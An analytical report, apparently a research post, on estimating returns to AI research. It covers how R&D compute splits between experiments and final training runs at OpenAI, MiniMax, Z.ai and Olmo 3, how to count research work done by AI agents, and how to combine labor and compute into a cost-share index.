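*Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025) uses press reports of OpenAI's budget, which gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was amortized, meaning that OpenAI's accounts spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it put actual research compute spending in 2024 at $2 billion. It added this to the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion of R&D compute, because OpenAI has not explained how it separates training from research.

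Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The estimated cost ranges from $130 million with every input at its lowest value to $1.2 billion with every input at its highest, and values near the middle give $400 million to $500 million. Epoch AI estimated that all the final runs together cost roughly $500 million, about 10 percent of R&D compute, so GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the final runs' cost.

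The budget figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year. The guess about amortization makes little difference. If OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute instead of $2 billion, the share of final runs would be 12 percent, and if it spent $3 billion, the share would be 8 percent. An error in the cost of GPT-4.5 could matter much more.

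Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, extended the method to two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared a year of spending with the models each company released over a year that began one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's development months before its release. They converted the training compute of most models into dollars with this formula:

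cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. They assumed 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and the simpler kinds of later training, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At those values, a run of 10^25 operations on the Nvidia H800 would cost between $12 million and $56 million. For reinforcement learning, the main text of their article gives a utilization of 5 to 20 percent, but the appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. The same number of operations would cost at least twice as much at the appendix's values as at the main text's.

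| Developer and period | R&D compute | Share used by final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours, without data generation | 17.8% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, which is too low because the R&D total still includes the compute used to develop them. Z.ai's figure covers rented compute but not the company's own hardware, so the true share of its final runs is probably somewhat below 12.3 percent.

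The shares for the three companies measure spending, not operations. Denain and Wu point out that chips used for experiments are idle more of the time than chips used for final runs, either between jobs or while researchers fix errors. If utilization is 35 percent for final runs and 15 percent for everything else, a final run that takes 10 percent of the spending performs 21 percent of the operations.

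The Olmo 3 figures are more direct, since Morrison and colleagues had the developer's own records of GPU-hours. Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82.2 percent. Its share was 68.5 percent in pretraining, where the final runs were large, and more than 91 percent in every later stage. It reached 97.5 percent in the stage right after pretraining, where the team tried many data mixtures.

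An earlier study by Morrison, Strubell and others, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), covered smaller models, focused on pretraining, and found that development took only about half the compute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase since then to additional training stages, each of which needs its own experiments.

Generating data for Olmo 3 took another 4.9 million GPU-hours on a different type of chip. Morrison and colleagues kept these hours separate because an hour on one chip is not equivalent to an hour on the other. Energy is a rough common unit, and their emissions estimates imply that data generation used about a sixth of the operating energy. Including it lowers the final runs' share from 19 to 16 percent.

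The company estimates and the Olmo 3 measurements agree that final runs take a small minority of R&D compute, but their measures of experiments differ slightly. The 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute that did not go to final runs includes data generation and any research inference as well as experiments, so experiments alone took less than 90 percent.

### How one budget gave two ratios

Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report about the same OpenAI budget. According to the report, OpenAI spent one third as much on research compute as on training compute, which matches the $1 billion and $3 billion above. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year in their data. By Epoch AI's definitions, however, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research compute as on final runs.

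| Counted as research | Counted as training | Amounts in 2024 | Research divided by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute as reported | Training compute as reported | $1 billion and $3 billion | 0.33 |
| Research compute, with amortization reversed | Training compute as reported | $2 billion and $3 billion | 0.67 |
| All R&D compute except final runs | Final runs of released models | $4.5 billion and $0.5 billion | 9.4 |

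Most of the difference comes from about $2.5 billion listed as training in OpenAI's budget but not spent on the final training run of a released model. That label is reasonable because most experiments on language models involve training one.

Whitfill and Wu misapplied the ratio from OpenAI's budget by multiplying it by the cost of final training runs. Their training figures come from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which covers final runs but not everything in OpenAI's training budget. For 2024, one third of the cost of OpenAI's final runs is about $0.16 billion, while Epoch AI's definitions give $4.5 billion for research, about 28 times as much.

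An error of that size would not affect growth rates if it stayed constant. The Olmo studies suggest that it might not stay constant, because development compute rose from about the same as final-run compute to 4.6 times as much. If a company's final-run compute grew tenfold while its ratio of development to final-run compute rose by the same factor as Olmo's, its experiment compute would grow 46-fold, but an estimate that assumed a fixed ratio would show only tenfold growth. Whitfill and Wu call research compute the coarsest of their variables and acknowledge that a changing ratio could make their estimates wrong.

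The same ambiguity affects other companies. Epoch AI cites a press report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. If "training" includes experiments, the $4.1 billion is close to Anthropic's total spending on R&D compute. If it means only final runs, that total could be several times larger, which is hardly possible given the company's expenses. It is therefore much more likely that "training" includes experiments.

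### Dollars, chips, operations and experiments

The measured growth rate of experiment compute depends on the unit used, even when the coverage is the same. Company accounts report dollars, but these reflect changes in price as well as quantity. A simple chip count gives old and new models equal weight, so Epoch AI converts chips into H100 equivalents. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI counts the chips a developer uses, including rented ones. Including rented chips matters because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware.

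Operations measure the calculations that the chips actually perform, which also depends on utilization. Some analysts also multiply operations by software efficiency.

The last unit is the number of near-frontier experiments, which Whitfill and Wu introduce because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. They define it as:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / final-run compute

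The factor x measures how well researchers can predict large-scale results from small tests. It is 1 if only a full-size test is informative, and 1,000 if a test with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative.

In the following example, a company increases the number of chips it uses for experiments from 50,000 to 200,000 over two years. The new chips perform 2.5 times as many operations as the old ones and cost 25 percent more to rent. The company's final run grows from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, software efficiency triples every year, and x stays at 1. The last column gives r if compute is the only research input.

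| Unit | First year | Two years later | Growth over two years | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $1 billion | $5 billion | ×5 | 1.37 |
| Chips | 50,000 | 200,000 | ×4 | 1.58 |
| Operations | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^27 | ×10 | 0.95 |
| Operations adjusted for software | 5 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^28 | ×90 | 0.49 |
| Near-frontier experiments | 5 | 5 | ×1 | undefined |

If a company can run five experiments at the scale of its final training run, and the compute for experiments and for the final run both grow tenfold, it can still run only five. Measured by the number of such experiments, research input has not grown, so r cannot be calculated as a ratio of growth rates. Adjusting for software would not change the number of experiments, because better software makes experiments and final runs more efficient in the same proportion.

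Adjusted operations have a different drawback. Their growth rate is the growth rate of raw operations plus that of software efficiency, so if they are the only input:

r = g_A / (g_operations + g_A)

An r calculated in this way is always below 1 when raw operations and software efficiency are both growing, because the adjustment puts software efficiency on both sides of the estimate. It therefore can't be used to test whether returns exceed 1.

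The case for counting near-frontier experiments is strongest for methods whose value changes with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found the Transformer's does. The main objection is that companies run most of their experiments at a much smaller scale and extrapolate from the results. If each experiment uses 1/x of the final run's compute, a constant x doesn't affect the growth rate of the number of experiments, but x may rise. For example, if researchers learn to get the same information from a test with 1/200 of the final run's compute instead of 1/100, they can run twice as many experiments with the same total compute.

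Whitfill and Wu's data cannot show whether the number of near-frontier experiments has grown. They set research compute at one third of training compute, so their formula gives the same value, x/3, for every company in every year. They still find that the choice of unit reverses their conclusion about whether labor can replace compute.

Raw operations are the best unit for a main estimate because they exclude price changes and software efficiency from the input. The number of near-frontier experiments is useful for a low alternative estimate when final runs are growing quickly.

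### How fast compute has grown

No public data series tracks experiment compute at a frontier company over several years. Analysts therefore use broader measures, such as total chips or total R&D spending. The table shows the r that each measure implies if it is the only research input and software efficiency triples every year.

| Measure | Yearly growth | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's stock of AI chips | ×3.3 | 1.19 | 0.92 |
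| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | ×2.5 | 0.92 | 1.20 |
| OpenAI's compute spending, 2022–2025 | ×3.7 | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI's electrical power for compute, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | ×3.1 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| OpenAI's chips in H100 equivalents, same period | ×4.1 | 1.41 | 0.78 |
| OpenAI's total R&D spending, 2024–2025 | ×2.5 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | ×5 | 1.61 | 0.68 |

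The figure for the world's chips is an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Epoch AI's newer figure of 2.5, published on 29 October 2026, is the growth rate of additions to the stock, not of the stock itself. Additions were growing about sixfold a year in 2023. If they continue to grow 2.5-fold a year, growth of the whole stock will eventually slow to the same rate, because recent chips will make up most of it.

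Ho and Whitfill's rate of 1.3 for OpenAI's spending covers all of its compute, including chips that serve users, as do the power and chip figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that its power capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents, faster than its power capacity because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity.

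OpenAI's R&D spending rose from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to accounts that TechSpot reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* cites a Financial Times report that also puts the 2025 amount at about $19 billion. Unlike the other OpenAI measures, R&D spending excludes the cost of serving users, but it includes the pay of research staff.

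Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 6 a year (90 percent interval). This estimate measures final training runs, so it is a poor guide to compute spent on experiments if the share of compute used for final runs changes.

### When shares shift

If the share of compute used for experiments falls, growth in total compute overstates growth in experimental compute. Total headcount has the same weakness as a measure of research input.

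This appears to have happened at OpenAI in 2025. Its total computing capacity grew 4.5-fold, from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents. R&D took about 74 percent of its compute spending in 2024, if the $5 billion estimate is right. Epoch AI reports that by 2025 compute was split about evenly between R&D and serving users. R&D compute therefore grew only about 3.1-fold. In log terms, it grew by 1.12, which is 1.51 for total compute minus 0.39 for the falling R&D share. If compute is the only input, using R&D compute instead of total compute raises r from 0.73 to 0.98.

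These figures are approximate because they apply each year's average spending shares to year-end chip totals. Spending figures suggest slower growth. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. Allocating half of that to R&D gives a little over $8 billion, or 1.7 times the $5 billion of 2024. TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025 went to Microsoft, which rents it computing capacity. If all of that paid for compute, R&D compute spending at least doubled from 2024.

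The chip total grew faster than spending partly because computing got cheaper and partly because of timing. Chips that arrived in December 2025 count fully in the year-end total but added little to the year's spending. If spending is the only input, its 1.7-fold growth gives an r of about 2.1, more than twice the result from R&D chips.

World totals can be wrong in the other direction. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and less a year earlier. If its share rose from 9 to 12 percent while the world total grew 3.3-fold, OpenAI's own compute grew 4.4-fold. The world total grew by close to the estimated 3.1-fold growth in OpenAI's R&D compute only because the rise in OpenAI's share of the world's compute was nearly offset by a fall in the share of its compute that went to R&D. These changes may not offset each other in other years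 or at other companies.

If OpenAI's final training runs followed the industry's fivefold trend in training compute, the 3.1-fold growth in its R&D compute implies that the number of near-frontier experiments may have fallen by about 40 percent in 2025. The interval of 4 to 6 for the training compute trend gives a fall of between 23 and 49 percent. It is hard to check whether OpenAI followed the trend because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, data on the training compute of models since 2024 are scarce.

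When experiment compute is unavailable, total R&D compute is a much better substitute than final-run compute. Suppose R&D compute triples in a year while final runs' share of it rises from 10 to 20 percent. Final-run compute then grows sixfold, while the rest of R&D compute grows 2.7-fold, close to the growth of the total. If software efficiency triples, r is 1.12 when calculated from the rest of R&D compute, 1.00 from all R&D compute and 0.61 from final runs. The share could plausibly change this much in a year, because a single large model such as GPT-4.5 can account for most of a year's final-run spending.

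### What companies would need to publish

Denain and Wu call stock-market filings their best source so far. They used the MiniMax and Z.ai filings to estimate one year's split for each company, but measuring growth requires at least two years of figures with the same definitions.

The most useful disclosure would be a yearly table of chip-hours for each of the five uses, broken down by chip type. An analyst who also had the average utilization for each use could convert the hours into operations. The company would also need to explain how it classifies failed final runs, unreleased models and the answers that models write during reinforcement learning. If those rules changed, it would have to revise its figures for earlier years, as with staff data.

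Counting near-frontier experiments would also require the number of operations in each final run and the distribution of experiments by size. If the distribution showed that researchers were relying on smaller tests relative to final runs, that would be evidence that x is rising.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their experiment spending by research area and over time. They also ask for total R&D spending and a price index to adjust it for price changes. Each company would build its own index, because no existing one suits a budget that combines compute and wages.

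Companies that object to publishing so much could publish only the ratio of development compute to final-run compute, which Morrison and colleagues propose as the minimum. The ratio for Olmo 3 is 4.6. If companies reported it every year, outsiders could combine it with published figures for final runs to estimate growth in experiment compute, without learning what the experiments were. Morrison and colleagues recorded both kinds of compute for Olmo 3, which shows that a developer can do so even for a complicated project with several training stages.

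## Counting research work done by AI systems

A headcount measures all research labor only if people do all the research, because it counts a researcher who directs ten AI agents as one person. At AI companies, people did nearly all the research until early 2025. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic has said publicly that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. Staff at leading companies now give core research tasks to teams of AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, such as writing and running experiment code.

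Leaving out this work makes r too high. Suppose a company doubles its research staff in a year, while AI help raises output per person by half. Effective labor, which combines human and AI work, then triples. If software efficiency also triples, r is 1, but a headcount shows only the doubling and gives 1.58. In general:

r = g_A / (g_L + g_m)

Here g_L is the growth rate of headcount and g_m is the growth rate of the productivity multiplier, the factor by which AI help raises output per person. A constant multiplier, like any constant error, does not affect the estimate of r.

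Automation can also change the headcount. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company may need fewer researchers if AI lets a small team do most of the work. The headcount could then fall while research labor grows. But AI can also make people more valuable in the tasks that remain, which gives the company a reason to keep hiring.

### What companies have disclosed

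OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a model family, reports that coding inference's share of research compute rose 100-fold in six months. Because a share cannot exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. OpenAI did not give the starting or final share, and the effect on research input depends on them. A rise from 0.01 to 1 percent would hardly affect it, while a rise from 0.3 to 30 percent would change it greatly. Internal use of agents, counted in tokens, grew only about 22-fold over the same period. OpenAI cautions that neither figure measures research progress on its own.

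In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its work on a scale developed by Epoch AI.

| Automation level | Meaning | Share of work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI works with no human in the loop | None |
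| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | AI does less, or nothing | Less than 10% |

Raj's *AI is now building AI* puts the share of Anthropic's R&D work that Claude leads at below 1 percent in February, and Chan and colleagues put it at 1 percent in March. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* was still citing the August figure of 26 percent on 17 October.

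The index gives shares of work, so an analyst needs further assumptions to turn it into a quantity of labor. Suppose that, measured by the time people would have spent without AI, 26 percent of the work is led by Claude, 64 percent is collaborative, and 10 percent is at the lowest levels. Suppose also that supervising a task led by Claude takes a fifth of that time, and that tasks at the lowest levels take as long as before. With the same shares, output per person rises by a factor of 1.4 if collaborative tasks take 90 percent of their former time, and by a factor of 2.1 if they take 50 percent.

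Anthropic also had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* and other news reports. Converting agents to people by hours worked clearly overstates their contribution. Agents can work 168 hours a week, so 30,000 of them would equal 126,000 people on 40-hour weeks, at a company with about 5,300 employees. But Anthropic judged in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

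### Research inference compute

The compute used to run AI research agents is the most direct measure of their work. An analyst can count it in dollars, operations or tokens, but the company running the agents first has to separate research from other uses. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest doing this with software that labels each job on a computing cluster and each agent log.

Anthropic already makes a similar distinction. It reported that in one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of the compute for all its AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the compute for the AI-driven part. To calculate the second percentage, it must have measured the total compute for AI-driven research, which is close to the figure an outside analyst needs.

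Spending can fall even when AI systems do more work. OpenAI estimates that its smaller models, Terra and Luna, outperform Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of long professional tasks at about one-sixteenth of the cost. If the comparison held for research, a company that switched its agents from Fable 5 to one of these models would spend about 94 percent less for at least as much work. The number of operations can also fall without a drop in work when a smaller model replaces a larger one.

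The opposite error, overcounting the work, occurs when a company uses more compute for a small gain. OpenAI's "ultra" setting runs four agents in parallel by default. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 88.8 to 91.9 percent. That removed more than a quarter of the failures, which may justify the extra compute, but the four agents did not do four times the work of one.

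### Human hours replaced

An analyst can instead estimate how long people would have needed to do the agents' work. This puts AI work in the same unit as a headcount, but the estimate needs several corrections.

Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers has agents that finish 10,000 tasks a week, and each task would take a person four hours.

| Running total | Hours per week | Equivalent researchers |
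|---|---|---|
| All finished tasks | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| Without the 20 percent whose results nobody uses | 32,000 | 800 |
| With 27 percent of the rest counted at half value, because people would not have done them | 27,680 | 692 |
| After subtracting 8,000 hours that staff spend instructing agents and checking their work | 19,680 | 492 |

The 27 percent comes from an Anthropic study of its own staff. According to the news site Aigazine, this share of the work done with Claude's help would not have happened without AI tools. If nobody thought a task was worth four hours of a researcher's time, it should not count as four hours of research. The half value is a guess. The last correction avoids double counting the time people spend on supervision, which the headcount already includes.

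Total labor is therefore equivalent to 1,492 researchers, not 2,000. If the company had the same human staff and no agents a year earlier, and software efficiency tripled, r is 2.7 with the corrections and 1.6 without them. Even a constant error in the four-hour estimate would also affect r, because the analyst adds AI hours to human hours and the AI share is growing.

### Multipliers on human productivity

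Multiplying the headcount by a productivity factor avoids the need to list what the agents did. The corrected total in the example corresponds to a multiplier of 1.49. For real companies, most of the evidence comes from asking staff.

Cunningham and colleagues write that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers in May 2026 and found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April document describing the model, in which Anthropic's own staff reported a roughly fourfold gain. The two figures come from different groups of people, and Anthropic's staff may have had better models and more practice with them.

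The table shows what each figure would imply if the whole gain had come in one year, while staff doubled and software efficiency tripled.

| Evidence | Multiplier | r |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount alone | 1 | 1.58 |
| METR's survey | 1.4 to 2 | 1.07 to 0.79 |
| Self-reports in the Mythos Preview system card | about 4 | 0.53 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | about 8 | 0.40 |

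Lines of code are the worst of these measures. An agent can write a long program where a person would have written a short one, and it can write tests and tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Even useful code is only an intermediate product. The Decoder wrote that the real productivity gain behind Anthropic's eightfold figure is unclear.

Staff who estimate their own gains from AI may think mainly of the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a researcher spends 40 percent of her time on coding and AI makes coding four times as fast. The same work now takes 70 percent of the original time, so she gets 1.43 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, she would get only 1.67 times as much done. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint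 as Claude wrote more code.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that in self-reports, people may overrate a tool while it is new or underrate it once they are used to it. Researchers may also leave out a fully automated task because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

In August, four months after the fourfold figure, Anthropic judged that its research was not yet moving twice as fast. Both can be right only if quadrupling labor less than doubles the pace of research, which would mean a lambda below 0.5 or a shortage of something else, such as compute for experiments. Otherwise, the self-reports are too high.

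Cunningham and colleagues calculated their figure of 9 percent more research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index from that fourfold gain. They assume that AI gave little or no help in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. A 2025 trial even found that AI tools made engineers less productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. If the true gain was twofold, the figure falls to 4.4 percent, less than a third of the 15 percent needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

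Including a productivity multiplier noticeably lowers the estimate of r based on Anthropic's staff numbers. Without one, r is 1.11 for the period from the end of 2024 to September 2026. With one, r is 0.90 if the multiplier rose from 1 to 1.4 in the 18 months to August 2026, 0.76 if it rose to 2, and 0.57 if it rose to 4. The evidence best supports multipliers between 1.4 and 2 for mid-2026, with 4 as an extreme case. For years before 2025, a multiplier of 1 is probably close enough.

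### Adjusting AI labor for capability

Compute and agent counts both leave out improvements in the models. Cunningham and colleagues include them with this formula:

N = K × C^gamma

N is the effective number of AI researchers, K is the amount of research inference compute, and C is the capability of the model that runs on it. Gamma measures how much capability counts relative to the amount of compute. Capability has no natural unit, so C is defined as e raised to the power of the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Gamma is estimated at roughly 0.15 to 0.3, which makes one more point on the index equivalent to 16 percent more compute at the low end and 35 percent more at the high end.

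This difference becomes enormous when capability improves greatly. The table applies the formula to the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Gamma | Growth in N with the same compute | Growth in N with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | ×1 | ×10 |
| 0.15 | ×11 | ×110 |
| 0.3 | ×122 | ×1,215 |

The range for gamma rests on weak evidence. It comes from a 2023 report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson on how developers can trade training compute against inference compute. To get gamma, Cunningham and colleagues had to divide estimates from two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. The report and the models it covers predate today's coding agents.

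A constant gamma also implies that enough copies of a weak model can always replace a strong one. If gamma is 0.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 122 times the compute would do as much research as Claude Opus 4.8. Such substitution may be reasonable for routine experiments, but on a hard problem every copy of the weaker model might fail. Chan and colleagues report that even GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

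If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the formula implies that one more point of capability raises research effort by gamma times the share of research spending that goes to research inference. To match the 9 percent derived from the fourfold self-report, that share would have to be 30 percent with a gamma of 0.3, or 60 percent with a gamma of 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments. The self-reports may therefore be too high, or gamma too low. Or companies may still have been spending much less on agents than the agents were worth, which would fit with how quickly OpenAI expanded their use.

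Treating N as a separate input and also multiplying the headcount by a productivity gain would count the same AI work twice. N's weight relative to people and experiments depends on how the analyst combines the inputs.

### Records that would improve the count

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Five of them would directly help to measure research input.

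| Metric | What it would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular staff surveys | Reported gains for each type of task and each team | Answers are subjective |
| Time-tracking software | Hours spent on research tasks, on directing AI and on checking its output | Misses thinking away from the screen and raises privacy concerns |
| Researcher headcount by team and seniority | Human labor, without product or business staff | Individual performance is hard to compare |
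| Compute by activity | Research inference, separate from experiments and customer use | Companies may classify the same work differently |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of all research spending | Also rises when experiments or training runs get larger |

The capital share is easy to calculate but ambiguous. If a company spends $1 billion on research staff and $3 billion on research compute, its capital share is 75 percent. Another $1 billion of compute raises it to 80 percent, whether the money pays for agents or larger experiments. A breakdown of compute by activity would distinguish the two. It would also let analysts compare internal inference with inference for customers, since both tend to rise as a company grows.

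Time records would improve the multiplier by replacing the assumed 40 percent of time spent on coding with a measured figure. A more reliable but more expensive method is to give the same research tasks to people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. This measures the gain directly, but the tasks are short and well defined, so they may not represent a research project that takes months.

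Companies would collect most of these data themselves, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that the companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. The paper suggests that outside organizations could run the staff surveys with standard questions. For commercially sensitive figures such as compute by activity, it proposes that companies report confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals.

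## Combining labor and compute into one index

Estimating r requires a single growth rate for research input, but labor and experiment compute grow at different rates and have no common unit. Cunningham and colleagues combine them by weighting each input's growth rate by its cost share, which is its fraction of total research spending.

### Why spending shares can serve as weights

Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on research staff. If it divides its budget well, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research as the last dollar spent on staff. Otherwise, it could get more research by moving a dollar from one to the other. One percent more compute costs $20 million and one percent more staff costs $10 million, so the extra compute must add twice as much research as the extra staff. If one percent more of both adds one percent more research,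 compute contributes two-thirds of that increase and staff one-third, which are also their shares of spending.

The same argument works for any number of inputs. Let X_i be the quantity of input i and p_i its price. A company that obtains a given amount of research input, I, at the lowest cost buys each input up to the point where:

p_i = mu × ∂I/∂X_i

Here mu is the cost of one more unit of research input, which is the same whichever input the company uses to get it. Multiplying both sides by X_i and dividing by total spending gives the cost share of input i:

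S_i = (∂I/∂X_i) X_i / [sum over all inputs j of (∂I/∂X_j) X_j]

If doubling every input doubles I, a result called Euler's theorem makes the sum in the denominator equal to I. The cost share is then (∂I/∂X_i) × (X_i/I), which is the elasticity of research input with respect to input i. Research input grows at the sum of each input's growth rate times its elasticity, so:

g_I = sum over all inputs of S_i × g_i

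The assumption that doubling every input doubles I still allows for diminishing returns, which lambda in the Jones law of motion accounts for. The stronger assumption is that all inputs affect progress only through I, so a given amount of research input produces the same software progress whether people or AI systems supply it.

Cunningham and colleagues use three inputs: human researchers, experiment compute and research inference compute. They do not know each input's share, but they take both labor and experiment compute to triple every year, so any split between those two gives a growth rate of 1.10. They set aside the faster growth of research inference compute because its share is probably still small.

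That simplification becomes less safe as the share rises. Suppose research inference compute grows 30-fold in a year, a log growth rate of 3.4, while its share of research spending rises from 1 to 19 percent. This adds 0.03 to the growth of research input if weighted by the first year's share, and 0.65 if weighted by the second year's. Statisticians usually average the two shares, which gives 0.34. The shares therefore need updating every year when one input grows much faster than the others.

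### Deflating total research spending

An analyst who knows total spending but not quantities can get the same index from prices. Spending on each input is its price times its quantity, so growth in total spending has a price part and a quantity part:

g_spending = (sum of S_i × growth in price of input i) + (sum of S_i × g_i)

The last term is g_I, so research input grows at the growth rate of total spending minus the growth rate of an index of input prices. Bloom and his co-authors deflated research spending by wages, and this extends their method to budgets that also pay for compute.

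Cunningham and colleagues note that compute prices fall quickly while wages do not, so no ready-made price index fits AI research. Suppose a company triples its research spending from one year to the next and spends two-thirds of it on compute in both years. Over the same period, the price of compute falls by 30 percent, pay for the same grade of staff rises by 20 percent, and consumer prices rise by 3 percent.

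| Deflator | Change in price | Measured growth of research input |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | ×3.00 |
| Consumer prices | +3% | ×2.91 |
| Pay | +20% | ×2.50 |
| Compute prices | −30% | ×4.29 |
| Joint index of pay and compute prices | −16% | ×3.58 |

The company has 4.29 times as much compute and 2.5 times as much labor as before. Weighting those growth rates by two-thirds and one-third gives a 3.58-fold increase in research input, and only the joint index matches this figure. Deflating by consumer prices understates the increase because it doesn't account for the fall in compute prices.

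OpenAI's total R&D spending grew 2.5-fold in 2025. If its input prices had changed as in this example, its research input would have grown about threefold. This method still requires a rough cost share to weight the two prices, but it does not require a headcount or chip count.

### The index for OpenAI

Ho and Whitfill apply the cost-share index to OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. They use a growth rate of 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff, and give compute a share of 0.67:

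g_I = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

Research input therefore grew about 3.2-fold a year, compared with 3.7-fold for compute and 2.3-fold for staff.

The compute share of 0.67 is the average of two estimates. OpenAI's reported budget for 2024 had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which gives compute a share of 0.59. Ho and Whitfill get about 0.75 when they count only research staff, include equity and use a broader definition of R&D.

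Including stock awards lowers compute's share by raising the cost of labor, while leaving out product staff or including more compute raises the share. The table shows the size of each effect. The rows that include stock use Whitfill and Wu's assumption that salary is 40 percent of total compensation, and the last row assumes that half of the salaries go to research staff.

| Labor cost | Compute cost | Compute share | g_I |
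|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries, $0.7 billion | Research compute as reported, $1 billion | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| Salaries and stock, $1.75 billion | Research compute as reported, $1 billion | 0.36 | 1.01 |
| Salaries, $0.7 billion | Research compute with amortization reversed, $2 billion | 0.74 | 1.18 |
| Salaries and stock, $1.75 billion | All R&D compute except final runs, $4.5 billion | 0.72 | 1.17 |
| Research salaries only, $0.35 billion | All R&D compute except final runs, $4.5 billion | 0.93 | 1.27 |

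The fourth row has the best coverage of research compute and includes stock, and its share of 0.72 is close to the share Ho and Whitfill chose. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' pay, but that estimate covers the cost of individual models, not a company's whole research budget.

Even large errors in the share have a modest effect, because compute and staff grew at fairly similar rates. Moving ten percentage points of spending from labor to compute adds only 0.045 to g_I. Errors in the growth rates matter more. The compute growth rate of 1.3 is based on OpenAI's spending, so it doesn't account for falling prices. Replacing it with 1.41, the growth rate of OpenAI's chips in H100 equivalents, raises g_I to 1.23. But both figures include chips used to serve users. With the estimated 3.1-fold growth in R&D compute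 alone in 2025, and the lower estimate of 1.7-fold growth in staff, g_I is only 0.93, or 2.5-fold growth a year.

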